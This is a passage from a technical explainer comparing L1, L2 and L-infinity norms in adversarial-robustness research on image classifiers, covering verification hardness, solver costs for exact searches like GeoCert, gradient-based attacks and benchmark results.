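Weng and colleagues' proof starts from set cover, the problem of choosing the fewest sets that together contain every element. In the simpler version, each set becomes an input that is 0 or 1, and each element becomes a hidden unit that checks whether at least one chosen set contains it. The output is positive only if every element is covered, so the L1 distance from the all-zeros input to the nearest input with a positive output is the smallest number of sets needed. They then extend the proof to real-valued inputs.

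The proof covers only L1, but the version with 0/1 inputs also gives a result for L2. With 0/1 inputs, the squared L2 norm equals the number of changed inputs, so no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee the L2 distance within a factor of √((1 − o(1)) ln n) unless P = NP. The construction gives no bound for L-infinity, because changing every input produces no larger a distance than changing one.

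These are worst-case results and allow much better bounds on particular networks. They also depend on P ≠ NP, which remains unproved.

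## How much more does the quadratic program cost to solve?

The running time of a search depends on how long each program takes to solve, how many programs the search needs and, in a mixed-integer search, how many subproblems the solver creates by branching on the 0/1 variables. The norm affects all of these, sometimes in opposite directions. In the comparison closest to a matched test, a QP usually took about as long as an LP, and the L2 search was usually faster because it needed far fewer programs. With other solvers, L2 took roughly four to eight times as long as L-infinity.

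### One program

Solvers use three main kinds of method, and the squared L2 norm affects each differently.

An interior-point method, which solver manuals often call a barrier method, approaches the optimum through the inside of the allowed set, usually in a few dozen steps. Each step solves a system of linear equations. Let the rows of G hold the region, class and pixel inequalities. For the L2 program, which minimises δ₁² + … + δ_d², the matrix of this system is

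2I + GᵀDG,

where D is a diagonal matrix of positive weights that changes at every step. Under L1, eliminating the variables tᵢ leaves a different diagonal matrix in place of 2I. L-infinity also gives a diagonal matrix, plus one row and column for the common bound ε. The systems therefore have almost the same size in all three norms, and the quadratic term adds practically no work. This would change if the objective multiplied different pixels together, but the squared L2 norm contains no such products.

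A splitting method takes many quick steps, alternating between a simple linear calculation and moving values back within their limits. The quadratic term again only adds to a diagonal. It can even help, because it makes the dual problem smooth, which allowed the region search to solve its QPs on a GPU.

The simplex method benefits most from a linear objective, because it only has to check corners of the feasible region. An L2 optimum is usually not at a corner. In a problem with 784 pixels, a corner needs 784 binding constraints. If only 30 bind at the L2 optimum, the solution can still move in 754 independent directions, and the solver has to find the best point along them. An active-set method does this by guessing which constraints bind, minimising the quadratic with those constraints treated as equalities, and correcting the guess. The open-source solver HiGHS has such a method. According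 to Docs.rs' *highs-sys 1.14.1*, it factorises a dense matrix for the free directions, which here would be 754 × 754.

### Restarting after a change

Many searches solve a long series of similar programs, so a solver saves work if it can reuse its last answer. Suppose we solve an LP and then add a constraint that the solution violates. The old multipliers still give a valid bound on the optimal value, so the solver only has to repair the violation. The dual simplex method does this by making the violated constraint bind and releasing another one.

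The L1 problem with the condition 2δ₁ + δ₂ ≥ 0.6 has the solution (0.3, 0). If we add the limit δ₁ ≤ 0.22, the simplex method can start from that solution and reach the new one, (0.22, 0.16), in one step, by lowering δ₁ to its limit and raising δ₂ from zero. An interior-point method gains much less from the old solution because it needs a starting point well inside the new allowed set. In HiGHS, only the simplex solver can restart a modified LP from the old solution, according to Docs.rs.

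A QP can also restart if the solver keeps track of binding constraints. In the same example, the L2 solution moves from (0.24, 0.12) to (0.22, 0.16) when the new limit becomes binding. But not every solver tracks binding constraints by default for a single QP. According to Gurobi's *Parameter Guidelines*, the default for an LP is a concurrent optimiser, which runs several methods at once and keeps the first answer, while the default for a QP is a parallel barrier method. An L2 budget is a quadratic constraint, and Gurobi's *Method* lists only the barrier method for continuous problems with such constraints.

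Branch and bound is a different case because each subproblem changes only slightly from the one before. *MIP Node Method*, from the modelling system AIMMS, notes that Gurobi's barrier method is not available for MIQP subproblems, which leaves the simplex methods. Some solvers don't accept MIQPs at all. ManKier's *Package coin-or-HiGHS* says HiGHS allows whole-number variables only when the objective has no quadratic term.

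LPs also have better general-purpose GPU support. HiGHS can run a splitting method for LPs on an NVIDIA GPU, though according to its documentation the same method is unlikely to perform as well as simplex or interior-point methods on a CPU. The GPU method doesn't return a corner, so the simplex solver can't restart from its answer. The experiments described below didn't solve the LPs on a GPU, so they don't show how much a GPU would speed up an L1 or L-infinity search.

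### GeoCert: visiting regions in order of distance

Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019), in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, introduced GeoCert, an exact method that solves one program for each side of a linear region. It works as follows:

1. In the region of the original input x, find the distance from x to each side and to each piece of the decision boundary. Put these distances in a queue.
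2. Take the smallest distance from the queue. If it belongs to the decision boundary, stop, because it is the minimum.
3. Otherwise, enter the region beyond that side, add the distances to its sides and decision boundary to the queue, and return to step 2.

In the two-input network with x = (0.4, 0.2), the L-infinity distances in the first region are 0.1 to the side x₁ = x₂, 0.2 to the side x₁ + x₂ = 1 and 0.15 to the decision boundary. GeoCert first crosses x₁ = x₂ and finds no class B point in the region beyond it. The next distance in the queue is the 0.15 to the decision boundary, so the search ends.

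The smallest distance in the queue is always a proven lower bound, so GeoCert gives a useful result even if it runs out of time. It can also skip many programs. A side is at least as far away as the hyperplane through it, so GeoCert doesn't need to solve the side's program if that hyperplane is further away than a known adversarial example. The dual-norm formula gives the hyperplane's distance without a solver.

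*Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness* (Lim, Urtasun and Yumer, 2020) reduces the work with LayerCert, which first divides the input space using only the first layer's ReLUs and subdivides a region with the next layer's ReLUs only when the search reaches it. The early programs therefore have fewer constraints, and LayerCert computes the distance to each region only once. Lim and colleagues prove that, apart from ties in distance, LayerCert never solves more programs than GeoCert, and that each of its programs corresponds to a GeoCert program that includes all the same constraints and possibly more. On a network with three hidden layers of 20 units, LayerCert averaged 1,618 LPs and 63 seconds per image, compared with 3,298 LPs and 212 seconds for GeoCert.

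### The same networks under L-infinity and L2

Lim and colleagues tested both methods under L-infinity and L2 on the same twelve architectures, which distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s. They report averages over 100 images. On the network with hidden layers of 10, 50 and 10 units, GeoCert solved 48.8 LPs in 3.68 seconds under L-infinity, or 75 milliseconds per program. Under L2, it solved 22.0 QPs in 1.80 seconds, or 82 milliseconds per program.

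The table gives the same calculation for the basic version of LayerCert. The time per program is the total time divided by the number of programs, so it includes time spent on the rest of the search. "2 × 20" means two hidden layers of 20 units each.

| Hidden layers | LPs per image | Time per LP | QPs per image | Time per QP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 50, 10 | 28.4 | 55 ms | 15.3 | 50 ms |
| 2 × 20 | 227.7 | 38 ms | 36.4 | 37 ms |
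| 3 × 20 | 1,617.8 | 39 ms | 53.7 | 38 ms |
| 4 × 20 | 111.8 | 50 ms | 27.9 | 51 ms |
| 5 × 20 | 44.0 | 76 ms | 29.0 | 1,705 ms |
| 2 × 30 | 45.9 | 50 ms | 16.0 | 54 ms |
| 3 × 30 | 440.4 | 58 ms | 35.4 | 64 ms |
| 4 × 30 | 12.1 | 56 ms | 7.5 | 67 ms |
| 5 × 30 | 176.7 | 125 ms | 44.9 | 1,074 ms |
| 2 × 50 | 1,620.0 | 69 ms | 48.7 | 78 ms |
| 3 × 50 | 3,131.7 | 77 ms | 112.1 | 91 ms |
| 4 × 50 | 826.3 | 121 ms | 50.1 | 128 ms |

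On ten of the twelve networks, a QP took between 0.9 and 1.2 times as long as an LP. The two exceptions are probably due to solver failures. The main solver, ECOS, and the first backup, OSQP, often failed on the L2 programs, and Lim and colleagues then had to use a much slower solver, SCS. Changing the settings of ECOS and OSQP didn't solve the problem. Such failures were rare under L-infinity.

On the same ten networks, the L-infinity search had to solve 1.5 to 33 times as many programs as the L2 search, so the L2 search was faster overall. This is probably because of the ball's shape, since GeoCert has to visit every region that the ball around x meets before the ball reaches the decision boundary. On a network with hidden layers of 10, 50 and 10 units, Jordan and colleagues measured average minimum distances of 0.191 under L-infinity and 1.555 under L2. Ignoring the pixel limits, the corners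 of an L-infinity box of radius 0.191 are 0.191 × 28 ≈ 5.3 from its centre in L2 distance, so the box can reach many regions that the L2 ball doesn't.

The comparison is imperfect because the searches stopped at a radius of 0.3 under L-infinity and 3.0 under L2, and these limits don't allow the same perturbations. Both limits are well above the average minimum distances, so they probably affected only a minority of images. Some searches also ran out of time after 30 minutes, including at least one for every method on the 3 × 50 network under L-infinity.

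The choice of solver matters more. ECOS is an interior-point solver for cone programs, which include LPs and SOCPs, and it handles the LP and the QP in much the same way. The test therefore did not use the simplex method, which could have solved the LPs faster. The modelling package CVXPY prepared every program, and its overhead may also have hidden part of the difference between the norms.

### The same search with a different solver

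Jordan and colleagues ran both the original GeoCert code, which uses Gurobi, and a mixed-integer program on 128 MNIST images. They let each method run until it found the exact minimum. Their ranking of the norms was the opposite of Lim and colleagues' ranking.

| Hidden layers | Method | L-infinity | L2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 50, 10 | GeoCert | 1.30 s | 4.79 s | 3.7 |
| 10, 50, 10 | Mixed-integer | 0.95 s | 4.03 s | 4.3 |
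| 20, 20 | GeoCert | 4.03 s | 21.85 s | 5.4 |
| 20, 20 | Mixed-integer | 0.69 s | 5.83 s | 8.5 |

Jordan and colleagues don't report how many programs GeoCert solved, but the later test by Lim and colleagues allows an estimate. In that test, GeoCert needed 2.2 times as many programs under L-infinity as under L2 on the first architecture and 8.7 times as many on the second. If the original runs had similar ratios, a QP took about 8 times as long as an LP on the first network and 47 times as long on the second. The estimate is rough because Lim and colleagues trained their own networks and changed the code. Still, it suggests that a fast LP solver can turn a negligible difference in time per program into a large one.

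The mixed-integer results are the most direct evidence on the search over 0/1 variables, because the networks and the number of ReLUs are the same in both norms. The MIQP took 4.3 and 8.5 times as long as the MILP. The published times don't show whether the MIQP needed more subproblems or more time per subproblem.

Jordan and colleagues also tried GeoCert and the mixed-integer solver on a larger network, with three hidden layers of 20 units. They allowed five minutes per image, which wasn't enough for either method to finish. On the five images they list, GeoCert proved lower bounds of 1.36 to 2.50, while the mixed-integer solver proved 1.0 or 2.0. But they had the mixed-integer solver test only distances of 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on, so it could not return a value in between.

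### Replacing the square with straight lines

A solver that handles only MILPs can still search under L2 approximately if straight segments replace the curve δᵢ². Suppose u = |δᵢ| lies between two neighbouring breakpoints, p and q. The segment that joins the curve at these points has height (p + q)u − pq, which exceeds u² by

(u − p)(q − u).

This error is largest halfway between the breakpoints, where it equals (q − p)²/4. With n evenly spaced breakpoints from 0 to 1, it is at most 1/(4(n − 1)²), so doubling the number of segments divides the largest error by four.

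The errors add up over the pixels. For 784 pixels and 17 breakpoints, the total error in the squared distance is at most 784/1,024 ≈ 0.77. If the true minimum distance is 1.5, the solver is guaranteed to find a perturbation no longer than √(2.25 + 0.77) ≈ 1.74. Guaranteeing a perturbation within 1% of the minimum distance would take 67 breakpoints. The actual error is often much smaller, because a pixel that doesn't change contributes no error.

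Near zero, the approximation behaves like L1. With five breakpoints, the first segment runs from (0, 0) to (0.25, 0.0625), so any change below 0.25 adds 0.25|δᵢ| to the approximate squared length. In the example with 2δ₁ + δ₂ ≥ 0.6, the approximate program returns (0.25, 0.1) instead of the true L2 solution, (0.24, 0.12). The approximate length is √0.0875 ≈ 0.296, which is 10% more than the perturbation's actual length of 0.269. The actual length is only 0.3% above the true minimum of 0.268. A perturbation can therefore be close to optimal even when its approximate length is well above its actual length.

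*Incorporating nonlinear distance metrics in mixed integer linear programming formulations* (Zhu, 2021), a bachelor's thesis, uses this approximation to compare norms within one MILP. The tests cover 100 MNIST images and small networks, with a fixed target digit for each image and a 300-second limit. The table shows average solution times with CPLEX, a commercial solver.

| Hidden layers | L1 | L-infinity | L2, 5 breakpoints | L2, 17 breakpoints |
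|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 8, 8 | 0.5 s | 2.4 s | 1.7 s | 4.3 s |
| six layers of 8 | 4.5 s | 16.8 s | 14.6 s | 28.4 s |
| 20, 10, 8, 8 | 19.5 s | 62.7 s | 58.2 s | 99.0 s |
| 20, 10, 8, 8, 8 | 41.9 s | 122.4 s | 100.6 s | not tested |

The L-infinity search took about three to five times as long as the L1 search, although both are MILPs, so a linear objective alone evidently doesn't make a search fast. On the largest of these networks, L-infinity needed fewer subproblems than L1, about 38,000 against 64,000, which means each must have taken longer on average.

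With 17 breakpoints, Zhu reports a gap of 1.38% between the approximate and actual L2 lengths on the network with six layers of 8. However, the reported L2 distances can't be correct minima. On the smallest network, the average L2 distance with five breakpoints was 11.12, while the average L1 distance was 7.70, even though a perturbation's L2 norm is never larger than its L1 norm. The L2 average also rose to 17.46 with 41 breakpoints. Those 41 include the original five, so the finer approximation is never higher than the coarser one and its minimum should not have risen. Zhu doesn't explain the discrepancy, which makes both the 1.38% gap and the L2 times uncertain.

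The L2 times are probably also longer than necessary. Zhu gives every pixel a 0/1 variable for each breakpoint, which makes 13,328 variables for 17 breakpoints, to ensure that the solver combines only neighbouring breakpoints. A minimisation doesn't need these variables, because the curve bends upwards and combining breakpoints that are further apart only increases the objective. It is enough to require each pixel's term in the objective to lie on or above the line through every segment. Consistent with this, going from 5 to 41 breakpoints on the smallest network left the number of subproblems at about 500 but raised the time from 1.7 to 11.3 seconds.

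### L2 budgets in binarised networks

Kim and Luedtke also timed their programs for binarised networks under different norms. In these programs, the L2 budget is a quadratic constraint. They tested the L2 and L-infinity norms on ten images and one network with hidden layers of 200, 100 and 100 units, running Gurobi with a one-hour limit for each problem.

Kim and Luedtke compared the basic program with two improved versions. One first calculates the range of each hidden unit's weighted sum and fixes the unit's output if the sign can't change. The other does the same and also looks for pairs of units whose outputs can't occur together, adding an inequality for each pair. The table shows the geometric mean times.

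| Version | L-infinity, 49 problems | L2, 22 problems | L2, 49 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 98.6 s | 1,215.6 s | not reported |
| With fixed units | 100.6 s | 9.3 s | 66.3 s |
| With fixed units and pair inequalities | 44.9 s | 10.3 s | 41.5 s |

The basic program solved only 12 of the 22 L2 problems within an hour, and the average counts each of the other 10 as taking exactly an hour. Fixing units first made the L2 search more than 100 times as fast but didn't help under L-infinity. The number of subproblems fell from about 9,800 to less than one under L2, but only from 1,298 to 1,265 under L-infinity.

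The likely explanation is that Gurobi can identify the fixed units itself from separate limits on each pixel, which describe an L-infinity budget exactly but are too loose for an L2 budget. The average L2 budget that the basic program could verify was 0.051. At that budget, if a first-layer unit has weights of 1 or −1 on all 784 pixels, the separate limits would let its weighted sum change by 40, while the L2 ball allows at most 28 × 0.051 ≈ 1.4. Since pixels move in steps of 1/255, the true maximum is about 0.66. Kim and Luedtke's method for fixing first-layer units finds this exact maximum.

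With both improvements, the times for the two norms were similar, at 44.9 and 41.5 seconds. This doesn't show that the norms are equally hard, because the budgets were not equivalent. Kim and Luedtke chose them separately for each norm and method, raising the budget after each success and lowering it after each failure.

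## How do gradient attacks change with the norm?

Most attacks on large networks approximate the loss by a linear function at the current point, solve the resulting small problem, take a step and repeat, rather than solving a linear or quadratic program. Each step usually takes one forward and one backward pass, so these attacks work on networks far too large for a region search, although they sometimes miss adversarial examples that a region search finds. The norm affects both the direction of each step and the correction that keeps the perturbation within its size limit.

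### The best step in each norm

Let g be the gradient of the loss that the attacker wants to raise. A small step s raises the loss by about g·s, so the best step of size η maximises g·s subject to ‖s‖ ≤ η. The maximum is η times the dual norm of g. For g = (2, 1, −0.5), the steps are:

| Norm | Best step | For this g | Rise in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | η times the sign of each entry | η · (1, 1, −1) | 3.5η |
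| L1 | η in the coordinate with the largest absolute gradient | η · (1, 0, 0) | 2η |
| L2 | η · g/‖g‖₂ | η · (0.873, 0.436, −0.218) | 2.29η |

Goodfellow and colleagues' attack takes the L-infinity step once. PGD takes many smaller steps and corrects the perturbation after each one.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an L1 attack that changes one value per step makes slow progress. SLIDE, an L1 attack that Tramèr and Boneh published in 2019, instead moves the 1% of values with the largest gradients, all by the same amount. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) shows that the pixel limits partly justify this. With the common L1 budget of 12, the formula in the table would change one value by 12, but no value can change by more than 1. The best allowed step therefore moves each value to its limit, largest gradient first, until the changes total 12. If the original values are spread evenly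 between 0 and 1, each can move by 0.5 on average, so the best step changes about 25 of them.

Croce and Hein's attack, L1-APGD, adapts the number of values it moves at each step. It starts with a fifth of all values. At regular intervals it counts the values that differ from the original in its best perturbation so far, and it moves two-thirds as many in the steps that follow. For the first 60% of its iterations it uses radii of 3ε and then 2ε, because good solutions are easier to reach from inside a larger ball.

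### Returning to the budget

A step can take the perturbation outside its budget. Projection replaces it with the closest allowed perturbation, where "closest" means Euclidean distance whatever norm defines the budget. Suppose a step leads to δ = (0.2, 0.1, −0.05) and the budget is 0.15:

- L-infinity: clip each entry to the range from −0.15 to 0.15, which gives (0.15, 0.1, −0.05).
- L2: multiply δ by 0.15/‖δ‖₂ ≈ 0.655, which gives about (0.131, 0.065, −0.033).
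- L1: move every entry towards zero by the same amount, here 0.075, and stop at zero. This gives (0.125, 0.025, 0).

The L1 rule subtracts equal amounts because shrinking any entry by 0.01 lowers the L1 norm by 0.01, while the squared distance rises faster the more an entry has already shrunk. To find the amount, we sort the entries by absolute value and suppose that only the largest k stay nonzero. The amount is then the sum of their absolute values minus the budget, divided by k. With k = 3 it is about 0.067, which is more than the third absolute value, so that entry can't stay nonzero. With k = 2 it is 0.075, which is less than the second, so k = 2 is correct. Sorting d entries takes time proportional to d log d.

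### Why the pixel limits matter most under L1

An L-infinity budget gives each pixel its own range, and the pixel limits only shorten that range, so clipping each pixel once is an exact projection. Under L1, the pixels share a budget. Earlier attacks projected onto the L1 ball and then clipped to the pixel limits, which gives a different result from projecting onto the intersection of the two sets.

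For example, suppose the original input is (0.9, 0.5), the L1 budget is 0.4, and a step leads to δ = (0.6, 0.4). The first pixel can rise by only 0.1.

| Method | Result | L1 norm | Distance from (0.6, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 ball, then pixel limits | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.2 | 0.583 |
| Pixel limits, then L1 ball | (0.05, 0.35) | 0.4 | 0.552 |
| Both together | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.4 | 0.510 |

The L1 projection turns δ into (0.3, 0.1). Clipping then cuts the first pixel's change by 0.2 without increasing the second's, so half the budget goes unused. The exact projection changes each pixel by |δᵢ| − λ, limited to between zero and the room the pixel has. Here λ = 0.1. Croce and Hein show that sorting finds λ in time proportional to d log d, as for the L1 ball alone.

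They also prove that projecting and then clipping never uses more of the budget than the exact projection, and usually uses less. In their simulation, the gap was large when a step changed fewer than 50 values, and SLIDE changes about 31 per step. L2 attacks can lose accuracy in the same way, but with the common CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5, no pixel moves by more than 0.5, so the limits on pixel values interfere less.

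On a CIFAR-10 network trained against L2 attacks, 100 iterations of SLIDE at an L1 budget of 12 left 32.3% of images correctly classified, while 100 iterations of L1-APGD left 27.1%. The exact projection alone improved SLIDE only slightly, so most of the gain probably came from the adaptive steps. L1-APGD also made L1 training more effective. A network trained with it reached about 60% robust accuracy at this budget, while an earlier network trained with an L1 version of PGD had less than 8%.

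*How Much Do ℓ₁ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) adds a cap on how far any single value can move. The exact projection still works, with the cap added to the existing limits on each value. Enforcing the cap at every step preserved up to 88 percentage points more attack success than clipping the finished perturbation, because the attack could shift its budget to other values.

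Their results also show that L1 attacks can still miss adversarial examples. On ViT-B/16, an ImageNet classifier, L1-APGD with a budget of 20 succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and on 67.3% with a cap of 4/255. Every perturbation that satisfies the cap is also allowed without it, so the uncapped attack must have failed on some images for which a successful perturbation existed.

### Linearising the decision boundary

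Minimum-norm attacks can linearise the margin between two classes instead of the loss. The search then becomes the problem of reaching one hyperplane, with the original class's lead b and the weights w calculated at the current point:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to w·δ ≥ b.

Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018) point out in *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming* that linearising the network makes the search convex in any norm, and that the attacker can add other convex constraints. With a fixed budget, they look for the perturbation that reduces the margin most. This is the best step from the first table, extended to other p-norms.

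Balda and colleagues suggest measuring robustness by averaging b divided by the dual norm of w over a test set, but without region constraints this ratio does not bound the distance to the closest adversarial example. In the one-input network, the closest adversarial example to x = 0.5 is 0.1 away, but the ratio is 0.4.

DeepFool solves the linearised problem for each class, moves to the nearest hyperplane, and repeats from there until the decision changes. It takes few steps, but the shortest steps may not add up to the shortest perturbation of the original input. In the one-input network, it would go straight to 0.9 and stop. DeepFool also leaves the pixel limits out of its calculation.

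FAB includes the limits on how far each pixel can move. Suppose w = (2, 1, −0.5) and b = 0.5, and the three pixels can move in the useful direction by at most 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3.

| Norm | Closest point without limits | Closest point with limits | Norm with limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | (0.143, 0.143, −0.143) | (0.1, 0.2, −0.2) | 0.2 |
| L1 | (0.25, 0, 0) | (0.1, 0.3, 0) | 0.4 |
| L2 | (0.190, 0.095, −0.048) | (0.1, 0.24, −0.12) | 0.286 |

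Clipping the first L-infinity solution would leave w·δ at about 0.41, short of the 0.5 needed to reach the boundary. To find the correct solution, we increase the change to all three pixels equally from zero. At first w·δ rises by 3.5 per unit of change, reaching 0.35 when each pixel has changed by 0.1. The first pixel is then at its limit. The other two add 1.5 per unit, so they must change by another 0.1 to supply the remaining 0.15. The rate changes only when a pixel reaches its limit, so we can sort the limits and go through them in order. For L2, we sort the pixels by limit divided by absolute weight. For L1, we sort them by absolute weight and move one at a time to its limit, largest weight first, until we reach the boundary.

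FAB also stays closer to the original input than DeepFool does. At each step it projects both the current point and the original input onto the hyperplane and combines the two projections. When it finds an adversarial example, it moves part of the way back towards the original and continues searching.

### Carlini–Wagner and the elastic-net attack

The Carlini–Wagner L2 attack turns the misclassification constraint into a penalty and minimises

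‖δ‖₂² + c · max(0, margin),

where the margin is the original class's lead at x + δ. A change of variables keeps every pixel between 0 and 1. For a linear margin b − w·δ, we can calculate what c does. If c is below 2b/‖w‖₂², the optimum is δ = cw/2, which doesn't reach the boundary. At any larger c, the optimum is exactly the closest point on the hyperplane. With the w and b above and no pixel limits, the threshold is about 0.19. In a real network the threshold is unknown, so the attack runs repeatedly with different values of c. Most implementations take 10,000 steps by default, and Cinà and colleagues had to shorten them to fit a limit of 2,000 forward and backward passes.

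The same approach works poorly for L-infinity because the gradient of that norm involves only the largest change. Carlini and Wagner therefore penalise every change above a threshold, which they gradually lower.

For L1, Chen and colleagues' elastic-net attack of 2018 adds β‖δ‖₁ to the Carlini–Wagner objective. After each gradient step, it moves every entry of δ towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero. This is the same operation as the L1 projection, except that the threshold is set in advance. The objective keeps its squared L2 term, so the attack compromises between the two norms. In the linear example without pixel limits, all three pixels change if β is below 1/7, and two change if it is between 1/7 and 1/2. From 1/2 upwards only one changes, and the solution is the exact L1 minimum, (0.25, 0, 0). At β = 0.2 the solution is (0.22, 0.06, 0), whose L1 norm is 12% above the minimum.

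### Attacks that adjust the budget as they run

Newer minimum-norm attacks need neither repeated runs over c nor a separate bisection over ε. FMN (fast minimum-norm) and the L2 attack DDN (decoupled direction and norm) take projected gradient steps, shrinking ε when the current point is adversarial and enlarging it when it isn't. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) turns APGD, the adaptive form of PGD, into a minimum-norm attack by adjusting ε in the same way. This version uses the dual norm of the gradient to estimate the distance to the boundary, sets the first ε from that estimate, and keeps the exact projection for L1. PDPGD, another recent attack, instead adjusts the weight on misclassification during the run.

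### Current benchmarks

Scionis and colleagues built a separate group of these newer attacks for each norm and divided a fixed number of forward and backward passes among the attacks. They chose the groups using 17 robust networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images per network and norm. They compared the groups with AutoAttack, the standard combination of two APGD versions, FAB and Square Attack. The maximum perturbation sizes for L1, L2 and L-infinity were 12, 0.5 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and 40, 3 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

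The table gives results on the 13 test networks. Each attack has a curve of robust accuracy against budget. The optimality score compares the area under that curve with the area under the curve for the smallest perturbations that any attack in the pool found. A score of 100% means the two curves coincide.

| | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimality, AutoAttack | 97.8% | 97.1% | 99.2% |
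| Optimality, new group with 4,000 passes | 97.8% | 98.8% | 99.3% |
| Optimality, new group with 12,000 passes | 98.9% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Networks where the new group matched or beat AutoAttack at the standard budget (12,000 passes) | 10 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 5 of 13 |
| Average change in measured robust accuracy, in points | −0.6 | −1.5 | +0.2 |

The optimality scores are biased towards the new groups, because the best-known perturbations came from the same pool of attacks and AutoAttack's curve is interpolated between ten budgets. The last two rows don't have this bias, and they show a clear advantage for the new group under L2, where it left 15.5% of images correctly classified on one ImageNet network, compared with 20.3% for AutoAttack.

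Extra computation explains some of the new group's advantage under L1. AutoAttack used at most 3,682 passes per image under that norm, and with 4,000 passes the new group matched or beat it on only two of the 13 networks. Under L2, the new group matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 with 4,000 passes, although AutoAttack used up to 7,006. Scionis and colleagues attribute the small differences under L-infinity to the amount of previous research on that norm, which leaves little room for improvement.

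None of the four older minimum-norm attacks is in this new pool. The best comparison of them is still AttackBench, in which Cinà and colleagues gave every attack 2,000 passes per image. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes the same benchmark and stresses that it measures how close an attack comes to the smallest perturbation, rather than whether the attack succeeds at one budget. The table gives optimality scores on three CIFAR-10 networks, using the best implementation of each attack that succeeded on at least 90% of images.

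| Norm | Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | Defence that obscures gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | DeepFool | 67.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| L2 | FAB | 96.9% | 95.6% | 1.4% |
| L2 | Carlini–Wagner | 96.0% | 95.5% | 79.0% |
| L2 | Best attack | 98.9% | 98.4% | 95.8% |
| L1 | Elastic-net | 82% | 86% | 83% |
| L1 | FAB | 83% | 88% | 10% |
| L1 | Best attack | 97% | 97% | 93% |

FAB and Carlini–Wagner were close to the best L2 attacks on the first two networks, while both older L1 attacks were well behind. On the third network, FAB still found adversarial examples for more than 90% of images, but the perturbations were far larger than necessary. DeepFool and FAB both use the linear formula to estimate the distance to the boundary, which may explain why this defence affects them so much. Under L-infinity, FAB scored 98.4% on a fourth network, compared with 27.0% for DeepFool.

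Scores are less reliable for attacks that often fail. One faulty implementation of APGD made a single forward pass and no backward passes, so by definition it should have scored zero, but its published L2 scores range from 56.1% to 70.9%.

The choice of implementation can matter more than the choice of attack. L1-APGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 with the original code and about 26% with another library's version, which used its passes on five random starts instead of one. The loss function matters too. When Liang and colleagues attacked an L1-trained CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 12 with the same general solver, 28.6% of images remained correctly classified with the cross-entropy loss and none with the margin loss.

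## Which perturbations does each norm find, and does robustness in one norm carry over?

Attacks in different norms can find entirely different perturbations. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, attacked normally trained networks on four image datasets under L1 and L-infinity, with budgets of 1 and 0.1 respectively on MNIST. On every dataset, no adversarial example found by one attack was within the other attack's budget. Robustness can still carry over to some extent, because a perturbation's size in one norm limits its size in the others.

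### Converting budgets

For a perturbation of d pixels:

‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₁,
‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d ‖δ‖_∞, ‖δ‖₁ ≤ √d ‖δ‖₂ and ‖δ‖₁ ≤ d ‖δ‖_∞.

If only one pixel changes, all three norms are equal. If every pixel changes by the same amount, the inequalities on the second line become equalities. For a 784-pixel image, √d is 28, so an L-infinity budget of 0.1 allows an L2 norm of up to 2.8 and an L1 norm of up to 78.4.

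A classifier robust to L-infinity perturbations of up to 0.1 is not necessarily robust to L2 perturbations of up to 2.8. Changing one pixel by 0.11 gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.11, which is well below 2.8 but exceeds the L-infinity limit of 0.1. The table shows what robustness up to a radius r guarantees in the other norms for 784 pixels.

| Robust up to r under | Guaranteed L1 radius | Guaranteed L2 radius | Guaranteed L-infinity radius |
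|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | r | r/28 | r/784 |
| L2 | r | r | r/28 |
| L-infinity | r | r | r |

You therefore can't tell from the numbers alone which of two budgets is stricter. At the usual CIFAR-10 budgets (12 for L1, 0.5 for L2 and 8/255 for L-infinity), none of the three balls contains another. For example, the L-infinity ball includes perturbations with an L2 norm of 1.74, while the L2 ball includes perturbations that change one value by 0.5, about 16 times the L-infinity limit.

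### What each norm treats as small

L-infinity suits rounding errors but doesn't measure how many pixels change. L2 suits random sensor noise. Independent noise with standard deviation σ has an L2 norm of about 28σ on a 784-pixel image. L1 suits specks or faulty pixels, although 100 changes of 0.01 have the same L1 norm as one change of 1.

None of the norms depends on where the changed pixels are or what they depict. The table compares three changes to a handwritten digit.

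| Change to a 28 × 28 image | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move every pixel 0.1 towards grey | 78.4 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| Turn six black pixels white | 6 | 2.45 | 1 |
| Move a stroke 20 pixels tall and 2 wide sideways by one pixel | 40 | 6.32 | 1 |

Six white pixels could close the top of a 4 and turn it into a 9. The other two changes leave the digit the same, yet both are larger than the six-pixel change under L1 and L2. An L1 or L2 budget large enough to include the shifted stroke therefore also includes changes that alter the correct answer, and a classifier that gave the same label to every image within that budget would be wrong on some of them.

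### From L1 and L-infinity to L2

If the decision boundary is a hyperplane, guarantees in the two linear-program norms imply a much stronger L2 guarantee than the conversion table does. Suppose the target class wins where w·δ ≥ b, and this half-space misses both the L1 ball of radius ε₁ and the L-infinity ball of radius ε_∞. By the dual-norm formulas for the distance to a hyperplane,

‖w‖_∞ ≤ b/ε₁ and ‖w‖₁ ≤ b/ε_∞.

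Each wᵢ² is at most ‖w‖_∞|wᵢ|. Adding these up gives

‖w‖₂² ≤ ‖w‖_∞ ‖w‖₁ ≤ b²/(ε₁ε_∞).

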